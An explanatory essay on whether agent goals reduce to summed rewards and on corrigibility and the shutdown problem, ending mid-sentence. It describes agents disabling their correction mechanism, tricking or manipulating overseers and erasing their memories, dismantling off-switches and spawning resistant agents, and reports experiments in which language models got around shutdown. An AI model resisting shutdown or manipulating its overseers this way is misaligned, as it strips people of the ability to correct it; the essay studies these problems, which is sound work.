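The right test depends on how people will use the agent. A company that gives its purchasing agent half-finished jobs, with no record of what came before, needs each decision to make sense on its own. If sellers can read the agent's code and predict what it will do, a reputation for carrying out costly plans may save the company more than it loses on any one purchase. But judging by policy lets a bad agent defend almost any purchase as part of a plan for circumstances that never arose. The company should therefore record the plan before the job starts and count any purchase that departs from it as a failure.

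## Checking whether goals can be written as a reward added up step by step

Arguments about AI agents often assume that an agent gets a reward in each state it passes through and tries to maximize the total. This is the standard setup in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error using numerical rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximizing the expected total of such a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and these go beyond the four VNM axioms.

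### A goal that rewards for places can't express

Suppose a security robot makes two stops per shift, each at place X or place Y. Its owner wants it to check both places, so the histories XY and YX are worth 1, and XX and YY are worth 0. If the robot ranks lotteries over these four histories by the probability that it visits both places, it satisfies all four axioms.

We can try to reproduce these values by adding a reward r1 for the place it visits first and a reward r2 for the place it visits second. We need:

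- r1(X) + r2(Y) = 1
- r1(Y) + r2(X) = 1
- r1(X) + r2(X) = 0
- r1(Y) + r2(Y) = 0

The first two equations add up to 2 and the last two to 0, but both sums contain the same four terms, so no rewards satisfy all four equations. Discounting the second stop doesn't help, because r2 can already be any size.

Rewards for places can't even rank the histories correctly. Preferring XY to XX requires a higher reward for Y than for X at the second stop, but preferring YX to YY requires the opposite.

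Rewards can still get the robot to do what its owner wants. If it earns 1 for starting at X and 1 for finishing at Y, then XY scores 2, more than any other option. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that rewarding an agent for following a fixed rule makes that rule optimal. Shah made a similar point with his twitching robot. But with our rewards, YY scores 1 and YX scores 0, so if a locked door forces the robot to start at Y, it will stay there and never check X.

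### Rewarding moves, or adding memory

We can fix this by giving the robot a reward of 1 for moving from one place to the other and 0 for staying put. This works only because a shift has two stops, so a single step covers the whole history.

Suppose we add a third stop, and the owner still wants the robot to check each place at least once. XYX and XYY are both worth 1, so a final move from Y to X must earn the same as a final stay at Y. But YYX is worth 1 and YYY is worth 0, so the same move must also earn 1 more than staying.

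The other remedy is to include memory in the state, so that it records which places the robot has visited as well as where it is. We can then give a reward of 1 when the robot first reaches its second place, however many stops it makes. This greatly increases the number of states. A robot that patrols 20 rooms has 20 states if the state records only its location, and more than ten million if the state also records the set of rooms it has visited. If the robot learns the value of each state separately, it needs far more experience.

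Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general way to construct states from histories. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same place and leave the agent with the same preferences about what to do next. There may be uncountably many of these states even if there are finitely many places.

If the state contains the entire history, every utility function over histories can be written as a sum of rewards. The reward at each step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues note that this makes the reward hypothesis trivially true for any agent that satisfies the VNM axioms, but that an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute the reward. They therefore ask when a *Markov* reward exists, meaning one that depends only on the agent's most recent experience.

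### Stationarity

Economists faced the same question about consumption over time. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over infinite consumption programs. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate his two main conditions, using αx for the program that begins with consumption α and then follows program x one period late.

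- *Stationarity*: αx ≽ αy if and only if x ≽ y, for all programs x and y and all consumptions α.
- *Initial-tradeoff independence*: αβx ≽ γδx if and only if αβy ≽ γδy, for all programs x and y and all consumptions α, β, γ and δ.

They prove that these conditions, together with completeness, transitivity and some technical requirements, are equivalent to discounted utility. The value of a program is then u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) and so on, with the same ρ between 0 and 1 at every step. One technical requirement is that the sufficiently remote future has little effect on preferences. The theory has no lotteries, so its conditions don't include the independence axiom.

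HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains that under stationarity, anyone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. This rules out the agent that would wait for $15 only when both payments were far away. But it also rules out some people whose plans never reverse, such as Strotz, who plans to drink champagne on his birthday. Delaying his whole plan by a day would change how he ranked champagne against other drinks. Caring about a date isn't irrational, so stationarity is a modeling convenience.

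HET Website also argues for discounting on ethical grounds, because otherwise the infinite future overwhelms any single generation, so that generation no longer counts. This doesn't follow if we compare running totals, as Bowling and colleagues do. If two programs differ only in the first generation's welfare, their running totals differ by that amount at every step. But undiscounted totals do imply that a tiny permanent gain for every later generation can justify starving the first, which many people would reject.

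### Ignoring how the agent got here

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add conditions to the VNM axioms for an agent that moves between states. Here τ·L means following the history τ and then facing the lottery L.

- *Memorylessness*: for all states s, histories τ that end in s, and lotteries L and M that start from s, τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.
- *Additivity*: for all states s, histories τ₁ and τ₂ that end in s, lotteries L and M that start from s, lotteries N and K, and probabilities p, p(τ₁·L) + (1−p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1−p)K if and only if p(τ₂·L) + (1−p)N ≽ p(τ₂·M) + (1−p)K.

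Memorylessness means that the past can't affect how the agent ranks its possible futures. The robot with three stops violates this if its state is just its location, because it prefers to go to X after YY but has no preference about where to go after XY.

Under additivity, the past also can't affect how much the agent cares about the difference between two futures. Suppose a driver is delivering eggs and a bumpy road breaks half of them, so every later delivery is worth half as much. The driver still ranks the remaining routes in the same order, so the driver's preferences can be memoryless. But the driver would now accept less risk elsewhere to secure the better route, which violates additivity.

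Bowling and colleagues use a single extra condition, which includes a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step t:

- *Temporal γ-indifference*: for all lotteries A and B over histories, and every step t, the agent is indifferent between

 1/(γ(t)+1) (t·A) + γ(t)/(γ(t)+1) B and 1/(γ(t)+1) (t·B) + γ(t)/(γ(t)+1) A.

If γ(t) is 1, for example, an agent facing an even chance of histories A and B doesn't care which one we delay by putting t in front. In general, the two lotteries have the same expected utility, so u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)). Adding t at the front therefore multiplies the difference in utility between two futures by γ(t). If B is the empty history and we set its utility to 0, we get u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), so u(t) is the reward for step t.

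The robot with two stops fails this condition if each stop is a step. After a first stop at X, finishing at Y is better than finishing at X by 1, but after a first stop at Y, it is worse by 1. Since γ can't be negative, no values for X and Y on their own fit both cases.

Each condition gives the utility function a different form:

| Added to the VNM axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h |
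|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number, which can be different for every history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) is above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where γ(t) is from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |

Bowling and colleagues say that their condition becomes equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any number from 0 upward, but we have to exclude 0. If γ(t) is 0, the agent is indifferent between all futures after t, even those it would otherwise rank, and memorylessness forbids this. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts their condition to agents with one fixed discount. It requires that shrinking every total reward by the discount factor also shrink all differences in utility by a common factor.

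Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also consider a stronger condition, path-obliviousness, under which only the starting and final states matter. They say chess satisfies it but gymnastics and diving don't, because judges score the whole performance. But a sport can violate path-obliviousness and still satisfy additivity if the judges score each move and add up the points.

### Discounts that depend on the situation

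Pitis argues that a fixed discount excludes reasonable preferences. His agent ranks prospects, each of which is a state together with a policy to follow from there. He assumes that these preferences don't depend on the time or on earlier history. To four axioms equivalent to VNM's, he adds three:

- *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions*: if two policies generate identical random processes from state s, the agent is indifferent between following one or the other from s.
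- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent prefers taking action a in state s and then following policy Π to taking a and then following policy Ω if and only if it prefers Π to Ω when starting from the lottery over next states that a produces.
- *Horizon continuity*: as n grows, the utility of following Π for n steps and Ω thereafter approaches the utility of following Π forever.

The value of an action is then a reward plus a discount times the expected utility of what follows, and the reward and discount can both depend on the state and the action. In his example, an agent walks forever beside a cliff on one of three paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up.

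Suppose that from the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80 and jumping after one more step is worth 70. From the high path, heading down at once is worth 70 and doing so after one more step is worth 60. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the reward per step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path. Staying forever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path. Staying on the high path should be worth 50 more than staying on the middle one, but it is worth 10 less with this or any other fixed discount below 1.

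Giving each path its own discount solves the problem. A reward of 0 and a discount of 7/8 fit the middle path, and a reward of 25 and a discount of 1/2 fit the high one.

The discount can exceed 1 for some actions, as long as later rewards eventually shrink. Earlier writers ruled this out by imagining an agent that repeats one step forever. Pitis replies that agents don't have to evaluate impossible histories, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same opening pawn move every turn.

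Dynamic consistency is the most plausible requirement of rationality among his three axioms, for the reasons that apply to carrying out plans in general. Horizon continuity is harder to defend, because an extreme goal can violate it without being obviously irrational. For example, a curator might care only that a painting survives forever. To her, protecting it for n years and then burning it is worthless, however large n is, while protecting it forever has full value.

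### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways of giving an agent a task: naming the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking histories. For each, they found an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

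Bowling and colleagues explain two of the counterexamples. In one, an acceptable policy must take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. This has the same structure as the robot's XY and YX, and violates temporal γ-indifference. In the other, the task specifies what the agent should do in a state that it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this by assuming that policies leading to the same histories are equally good. The judge who wants to be someone who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody offers one, would reject this assumption.

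Other goals can't be written as a sum of rewards because they violate the VNM axioms themselves. Suppose a company wants as many deliveries as possible, with no more than one complaint a day on average. Plan A makes 5 deliveries and causes 1 complaint a day. Plan B makes 8 deliveries but causes 2 complaints, which exceeds the limit, so the company prefers A. If the company closes on half of all days, chosen at random, A averages 2.5 deliveries and half a complaint, and B averages 4 deliveries and 1 complaint. The company now prefers B, because it is within the limit. The chance of closing is the same under both plans, so this reversal violates independence.

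Caution can cause a similar problem. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If its goal heavily penalizes variation in the total, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding memory to the state.

That handles this example, but the goal also violates independence. If the agent scores each lottery by its average minus three times its variance, a guaranteed total of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed total of 2 scores 2, but an even chance of the two scores 1 − 3 = −2. Under independence, a mixture can't be worse than both of its parts.

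*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines goals with several objectives, risk-sensitive goals, and modal goals, which concern what is possible, such as always being able to go back. One response is to stop representing reward as a single number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a framework for lexicographic rewards, which put goals in strict order of priority and so can violate continuity, as the purchasing agent's lexical preferences did.

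### Whether a rational agent must ignore the past

Suppose Ana promised on Monday to bring her neighbor soup on Tuesday. On Tuesday she prefers visiting him to going to the movies, but she would have preferred the movies if she hadn't promised. If the state includes only her situation on Tuesday evening, she violates memorylessness, because her preference depends on what she did on Monday.

Fairness and variety lead to the same kind of violation. If two children take turns picking the Friday movie, the fair choice this week depends on who picked last week. A tourist who spends one day at a museum may want to spend the next at the beach, though she would have been just as happy with the reverse order. Over two weeks for the children and two days for the tourist, these goals are exactly the same as the robot's.

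None of these people seems irrational, and the usual exploitation arguments don't show that they are. They can rank lotteries over whole histories by expected utility and carry out the plans they made at the start. For example, after visiting X, the robot still prefers to visit Y, as it planned. Hammond's premise that the rest of a decision tree can be treated as a separate tree doesn't show that they are irrational either, because the consequences in his trees can include everything that happened earlier.

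Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a different reason. They find it reasonable to assume that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it also contains everything needed to compare possible futures. But a fact can matter for comparing futures without helping to predict them. For example, many people think they should keep a promise to someone who has since died, even though the promise may have no effect on what happens.

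We could add the promise to the state, as they suggest doing when a goal depends on the past. Ana would then satisfy memorylessness, but so would anyone else if we added enough to the state. Memorylessness restricts an agent only after we have decided what the state may contain, so for ordinary states we should see it as a convenience rather than a requirement of rationality. The same is true of temporal γ-indifference and additivity, which are stronger conditions.

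Additivity is an especially poor fit for money. Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, argues that adding up utilities from separate bets is inconsistent with VNM theory. This holds for a gambler who cares only about her total winnings, unless every dollar is worth the same to her. If she values winnings by their square root, $100 is worth 10 and $200 about 14, so winning $100 twice is worth about 14, not 20. The argument doesn't hold for all goals, since a robot that gains 1 unit of utility for every visit to X has additive utility and satisfies the axioms.

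The economists Becker and Boyd say that additive utility came to dominate research on economic dynamics because it simplified the mathematics, while its plausibility was "pushed aside". Simplicity is a good reason to design an agent with additive utility, but it is weak evidence that an agent somebody else built, or one that learned its own goals, will have additive preferences.

### Inferring a sum of rewards from a utility function

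An agent that satisfies the VNM axioms has a utility function, but it is an error to infer from this that the agent maximizes a sum of rewards over states, or that it will want to keep running because every extra step brings more reward. The security robot, for example, has a utility function but gains nothing by continuing once it has checked both places.

An agent's success doesn't show that it adds up rewards either. Pitis proves that when preferences satisfy his axioms, an ordinary sum with a fixed discount can always reproduce the best policy and its value. The sum may still rank the other policies wrongly, as it does with the paths along the cliff. The difference appears when the agent can't follow its best policy, as when the locked door made the robot start at Y.

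To test whether an agent's goal can be written as a sum of rewards, we first have to specify which states the rewards are for. We can then bring the agent to the same state by different routes and offer it the same choice. If a robot choosing between places X and Y goes to X after visiting Y twice, but is indifferent after visiting X and then Y, its goal isn't a sum of rewards for places. If it chooses the same way each time, its preferences may be memoryless, but we still need to test additivity by checking whether it would take the same risk to get its preferred option after each route.

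## Judging whether coherence includes self-preservation and keeping one's goals

The security robot has no use for more running time once it has checked both places. But many people in debates about AI risk expect a coherent agent to protect both itself and its goals. They may mean any of three claims:

- The VNM axioms require an agent to preserve itself.
- Staying in operation helps an agent achieve most of the goals it might have.
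- Rationality requires an agent to keep its final goals, meaning the ones it pursues for their own sake.

An agent that wants only to shut down when asked satisfies all four axioms, so they don't require self-preservation. That agent is useless for anything else, though. It is harder to say whether an agent can satisfy the axioms, do useful work and still let people correct it.

### Turner's model

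Turner studied this question with a small model. An agent starts at place B and has ten steps to move among places A, B and C. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. People plan to correct it by replacing its policy with one that goes to a place they have chosen. The agent can disable the correction with its first move and then go wherever it likes.

Suppose A is worth 3, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1, and the correction would send the agent to C. The agent disables the correction because it can then go to A and get 3 instead of 1.

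There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three places, and C gets the 3 in two of them. The agent is willing to let people send it to C only in those two cases, or one third of the time. With more places, the fraction is smaller.

Turner says that allowing the correction could be strictly better than disabling it in at most one third of cases. That limit is too high, because allowing the correction can at best tie with disabling it. An agent that wants to be at C can disable the correction and go there by itself.

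The count changes if the reward can also depend on whether people corrected the agent. There are then four endings: C after a correction, and A, B or C without one. If all four have different rewards, C after a correction ranks highest in a quarter of the possible rankings, and in those the agent strictly prefers to allow the correction.

These fractions would be probabilities only if training were equally likely to produce every arrangement of rewards. When Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended Turner's work to agents in unfamiliar situations in 2023, they made a similar assumption, roughly that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that does best in training, whatever it rewards elsewhere. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that under this assumption an agent trained not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an unattended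 albino snake alone than to steal it. Current AI systems generalize much better than that, so Turner's fractions are weak evidence about how often trained agents will resist correction.

### Getting corrected on purpose

People want to be able to correct an agent because they may change their minds, so it should accept being sent to A, B or C, whichever they choose. A reward that depends only on where the agent ends up can't make it strictly prefer to accept all three corrections. To strictly prefer being sent to A, it would have to value A more than every place it could reach by disabling the correction, including A itself. It would be willing to accept all three only if it valued the places equally, and then it wouldn't care where it ended up.

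Turner calls corrigibility VNM-incoherent in this sense. If outcomes are defined only by where the agent ends up, an agent that lets people send it to C when it could have reached A, and to A when it could have reached C, has chosen C over A in one case and A over C in the other. The factory's robot did the same when it raised its arm if it was down and lowered it if it was up.

We can avoid the contradiction by making the reward depend on correction. Suppose every place is worth 4 after a correction, and A, B and C are still worth 3, 2 and 1 without one. The agent now strictly prefers to accept any correction. But when people are happy with the agent and don't plan to correct it, it will trick them into correcting it if it can, because it gets 4 if it tricks them and 3 if it leaves them alone.

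One of Turner's readers suggested giving the agent, whenever people correct it, a reward equal to what it loses from the correction, and penalizing it for disabling corrections. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating people, but Turner pointed out that it loses nothing either, so manipulation is still among its best options. In a case the reader had described, people are about to correct the agent anyway, and it can manipulate them into doing so one step earlier and then erase their memory of the manipulation. The result is the same, so an agent that cares only about results might do it.

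Another reader imagined an agent that should walk to the right end of a hallway when a switch is set to R and to the left end when it is set to L. If someone keeps changing the setting, the agent passes the same spot repeatedly in different directions, so it can't have a fixed preference for either end. It could instead prefer to stand at whichever end the switch indicates. But then, if it has almost reached the right end when someone goes to flip the switch, it has a reason to stop them.

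### Caring about how the agent gets there

Holtman objected that Turner's proof works only if preferences are about final states. He argued that corrigibility is a preference about the methods an agent uses, so designers will often need a utility function that evaluates the whole history, perhaps including each action.

Turner reported a function of this kind that someone had suggested to him. It gives 0 to any history in which the agent disables the correction, and otherwise the reward for the final place. An agent with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 then lets people send it to C, since 1 is better than 0. If they leave it alone, it goes to A and has no reason to seek a correction. Turner accepted that this mostly solves his example, but he called penalizing the disabling action a "hacky prohibition". Holtman replied that Turner had shown designers might need hacky prohibitions.

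Holtman is right that the axioms allow this, since outcomes can be whole histories. But the suggested function penalizes only one action. An agent that can talk people out of correcting it gets 3 instead of 1 without a penalty. A designer would have to anticipate persuasion, concealment, bribery and whatever else a capable agent might think of.

One reader doubted that even whole histories contain enough information to show whether people control an agent. That depends on what the agent would have done if they had tried to stop it, and a history includes only what actually happened. The agent can care about whether people control it if outcomes are defined as policies, but the axioms then exclude almost no behavior.

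Turner's own method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an agent for actions that change what it can achieve, compared with doing nothing. He tested it with an agent that would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled its off-switch. An agent that did nothing would soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch counted as a very large change, and the penalty deterred it. Turner thinks this falls far short of a general solution. It works in a narrow range of situations, such as when the agent will be shut down immediately if it does nothing.

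### Why many goals make it useful to stay on

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued from microeconomics that any efficient goal-directed system would develop certain subgoals, whatever its main goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that nobody has to program these subgoals in. Omohundro called self-protection a "drive", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called self-preservation a convergent instrumental value, according to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025). Such a value would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations. A robot can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it doesn't value its own existence.

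The argument for self-preservation doesn't depend on the independence axiom or on completeness. A robot that makes Allais's choices, which violate independence, still has to be running to fetch coffee. So an agent protecting itself is little evidence that it satisfies the axioms.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions exceptions in which other agents respond to an agent's goals or other properties. For example, if customers will hire only a delivery robot they can stop, the robot may make more deliveries by keeping its stop button.

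In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what would follow if an agent's final desires were selected at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that random desires produce only biases, including biases toward keeping one's desires and toward choices that leave more choices later. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that even an agent that likes to keep its options open might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the frightening conclusions.

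An agent may also have several goals. Suppose an assistant wants to finish a report and to do what its user asks. If the user tells it to shut down, staying on would let it finish the report but would mean disobeying the user. Thorstad argues that we therefore can't predict whether an agent will resist shutdown without knowing all of its goals and how much weight it gives them. Anyone who claims that this resistance would lead to an existential catastrophe also needs a reason to think the agent would resist even then, because many goals would be very hard to achieve afterward.

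In some experiments, language models have resisted being shut down. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 language models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the models were also told to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 did so 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared.

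The models had been told to complete a task, so they may have put that task ahead of an unclear shutdown notice. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to leaving it, but the order makes it prefer to drop the thing. To find out whether an agent values staying on more than obeying, a tester has to clearly ask it to stop.

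### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

An agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it, so Omohundro's argument seems to apply to goals as well. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). People who predict that an AI will preserve its goals, whatever those goals are, can rely only on means-rationality.

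For example, suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She knows this and doesn't press the button. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she never neglects a goal she has. On the view Southan and colleagues defend, she is never irrational.

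A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses. The paper already addresses this objection, arguing that abandoning a goal cannot make someone fail to achieve it while she still has it. The critic responded that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, and that keeping the goal is one of them.

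The usual definition of instrumental rationality favors the critic. According to *Rationality, instrumental* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012), we are instrumentally rational when we take necessary and effective means to our ends. Its example is someone who decides to give up smoking and therefore stops buying cigarettes and spends less time around smokers. Avoiding smokers presumably helps her partly by keeping her from changing her mind.

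The VNM axioms also support the critic's view if Marian's only outcomes are "blue" and "not blue". When she decides, she prefers the lottery with the higher chance of a blue wall, and pressing the button gives her that lottery. What she will want tomorrow matters only because it affects the chance that the wall will be blue. But her outcomes might include whether she still wants the wall to be blue. Someone who reserves a table at a Thai restaurant for Friday usually wants the meal only if she will still feel like Thai food, and she has no reason to protect her craving until then. Whether an agent should protect a preference therefore depends on what the preference is about.

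Another commenter similarly distinguished between ways of judging the future. Suppose Marian has a 0.9 chance of finishing the wall if she keeps that goal, but could replace it with the goal of leaving the wall alone, which she is certain to achieve. If she judges the future by the goal she has now, keeping it scores 0.9 and replacing it scores 0. If she judges each day by whatever goal she will have then, keeping it still scores 0.9, but replacing it scores 1. An agent that judges the second way doesn't protect its goals, but it has a reason to acquire easy ones.

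In the philosopher Simon Goldstein's proposal for corrigible AI, agents can change their own utility functions to satisfy their present and future utility functions taken together. The risk is that an agent that gives enough weight to the future ones may choose them because they are easy to satisfy.

In the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan accepted that keeping a goal is usually rational and denied only that giving it up is irrational. He also found it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals for other reasons. Gandhi, for instance, cared so much about avoiding murder that he would have refused to become someone willing to kill, and AI systems might care about some things in the same way. So even if Southan and colleagues are right about rationality, people still have reason to worry about AI systems that resist having their goals changed.

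### Agents that defer to people

Designers have tried to build useful agents that accept shutdown. One approach is to make the agent unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 0.9 chance of being worth 1 to them and a 0.1 chance of being worth −5. The expected value is 0.4 if it goes ahead regardless, but 0.9 if it lets someone who knows whether the plan is bad stop it. Such an agent satisfies all four axioms and prefers to have an off-switch.

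But the agent must already be trying to do what people want, and designers don't know how to guarantee that. It may also become less willing to defer as it learns. If it becomes certain that its plan is good, it expects no benefit from letting people stop it. If people sometimes stop good plans by mistake, it would rather ignore them.

Designers can also give a very large weight to deference to people. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes five utility functions, for deference, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and performing the task. The agent combines them in order of priority, with a limit on how much utility the task can add. If the priorities are finite weights, this agent can satisfy continuity, unlike the purchasing agent with lexical preferences, but it may then accept small risks of disobedience. Suppose disobeying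 lowers utility by 100 and the task can add at most 1. A 0.5% risk of disobeying lowers expected utility by 0.5, so the agent would accept that risk to gain 0.6 on the task.

### Planning with a wrong model

Holtman's design also places no restrictions on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent can make 10 parts in a day, there is an even chance that people will stop it before it makes any, and disabling its stop button would take as long as making one part. With an accurate model of itself, the agent expects to make 5 parts if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables the button. Holtman instead has the agent plan with a model in which pressing the button has no effect on its software. The agent then expects to make 10 parts if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables the button, so it leaves the button alone. Its real software still stops when someone presses the button.

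Holtman suggests two ways to produce the wrong model. Designers can train the agent in a simulation where the button does nothing, then stop it from learning once they deploy it. Or they can let it keep learning about the world outside its computer but give it a false description of what is inside.

One side effect is that the agent doesn't care what happens to the button. It won't repair a loose wire, and it may take the button apart if it needs the metal. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem with earlier proposals, saying that an AI that assigns zero probability to the button being pressed will tend to redesign itself without the useless button. Holtman says that in his papers he looks for ways to prevent or suppress such side effects.

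When a reader asked what would happen once the agent examined itself, Holtman replied that any learning agent could build an accurate model of its own hardware, but its designers can decide whether it uses that model. Yudkowsky was suspicious of teaching a simple AI that 2 + 2 = 5 because of how people will have to train powerful systems. They will give feedback while the AI is too weak to hurt them, then rely on it for tasks where a bad result could kill them before they could correct it. A patch that works during training may fail when the AI becomes more intelligent. Holtman thinks future machine learning methods are fairly unlikely to be incompatible with every known corrigibility technique.

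The comparison with arithmetic doesn't fit Holtman's design perfectly. His agent could know that the button works and still choose whatever would be best if the button didn't work, as a person can plan a route for a drive she knows she won't take. Yudkowsky's doubt is stronger if the agent can rewrite the part of itself that chooses actions. Neither has shown what a highly intelligent agent of this kind would do.

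### Betting on its own shutdown

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong suggested making an agent indifferent to shutdown, an approach researchers call utility indifference. If people shut the agent down, it gets the same utility it would have expected from continuing to run. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lists two known problems with this approach. The agent has a reason to make itself expect a very high utility just before a shutdown, and nothing prevents it from creating new agents that resist correction.

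Yudkowsky described a stranger problem with an AI that behaves as though people will press its button with a probability of exactly 10%, whatever it does. Such an AI could arrange for the button to be pressed if perpetual motion turns out to be impossible. It would then give that impossibility only a 10% chance and conclude that perpetual motion is probably possible.

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that such problems are hard to avoid. It considers an agent that should pursue some utility function U while being indifferent to an event, and states two conditions:

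- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- *Weak indifference*: if one action has a higher expected U than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

Weak indifference keeps the agent from paying to change the event's probability. The proof uses an imagined war between Northland and Southland. The agent can have a courier deliver a bet on either side to someone in either country. The courier is so good at arguing for peace that the country he visits will probably surrender. He charges a small fee for delivering a bet against the country he visits.

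| Courier visits | Bet on | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to bet against whichever country the courier visits, because that country will probably lose. Weak indifference requires the agent to prefer sending a bet on Southland to Southland rather than to Northland, because the bet then pays 0.1 more whoever wins. It likewise requires the agent to prefer sending a bet on Northland to Northland rather than to Southland. These four preferences form a cycle, so an agent that meets both conditions violates transitivity.

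An agent that gives a Northland victory a fixed weight w, whatever it does, never pays to influence the war. It therefore satisfies weak indifference, but no value of w makes it bet sensibly in both of the courier's possible destinations. If he goes to Northland, the agent values a bet on Southland at 0.9 − w and a bet on Northland at w, so it bets sensibly only if w is below 0.45. If he goes to Southland, it values a bet on Northland at w − 0.1 and a bet on Southland at 1 − w, so it bets sensibly only if w is above 0.55.

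An agent with utility indifference to shutdown will sometimes make terrible bets. Suppose it is designed to make paperclips and can accept a bet that creates one if nobody presses its shutdown button and destroys a million if somebody does. It accepts even if the button has a 99% chance of being pressed, although it will lose about 990,000 paperclips on average. It can still satisfy all four VNM axioms, because its own utility function includes compensation for being shut down, and the bet is bad only by the utility function its designers wanted it to pursue.

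One reader argued that designers shouldn't want an agent to always make sane pure bets. For example, an AI trying to increase human intelligence could run careful trials, or it could release a virus that makes people smarter and also makes them love the AI. If people are very unlikely to shut it down in either case, and the virus works sooner, the principle of sane pure bets requires the AI to prefer the virus.

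### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. He wants to train agents that have preferences between histories of the same length but none between histories of different lengths, where a history's length is the number of steps before shutdown. He calls this property Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The purchasing agent has a preferential gap between payroll's job and the laboratory's, but it might come to prefer one if the other became expensive enough. A POST-agent never prefers either of two histories of different lengths, however good the longer one is.

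Thornley argues that POST and some other conditions together make the agent maximize expected utility as if it couldn't affect how long it runs. Resisting shutdown takes effort and, by that calculation, gains nothing, so the agent doesn't resist. But like the agent with the fixed weight, it will sometimes make bad bets on its own shutdown. Hudson adds that very unlikely events can strongly influence its choices, which can make it perform badly or even resist correction.

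Like other agents with preferential gaps, a POST-agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. Thornley's reply to philosophers who call this irrational is that an engineer needs to know only whether such an agent is possible. If he is right, then even if rationality requires completeness, that requirement would not prevent anyone from building a useful agent without it.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained simple agents in this way. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay the end of the game. They got less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and Thornley's method also keeps an agent from remembering the lengths it chose before, so it does best by choosing at random. Cullen and colleagues scored the agents on two measures:

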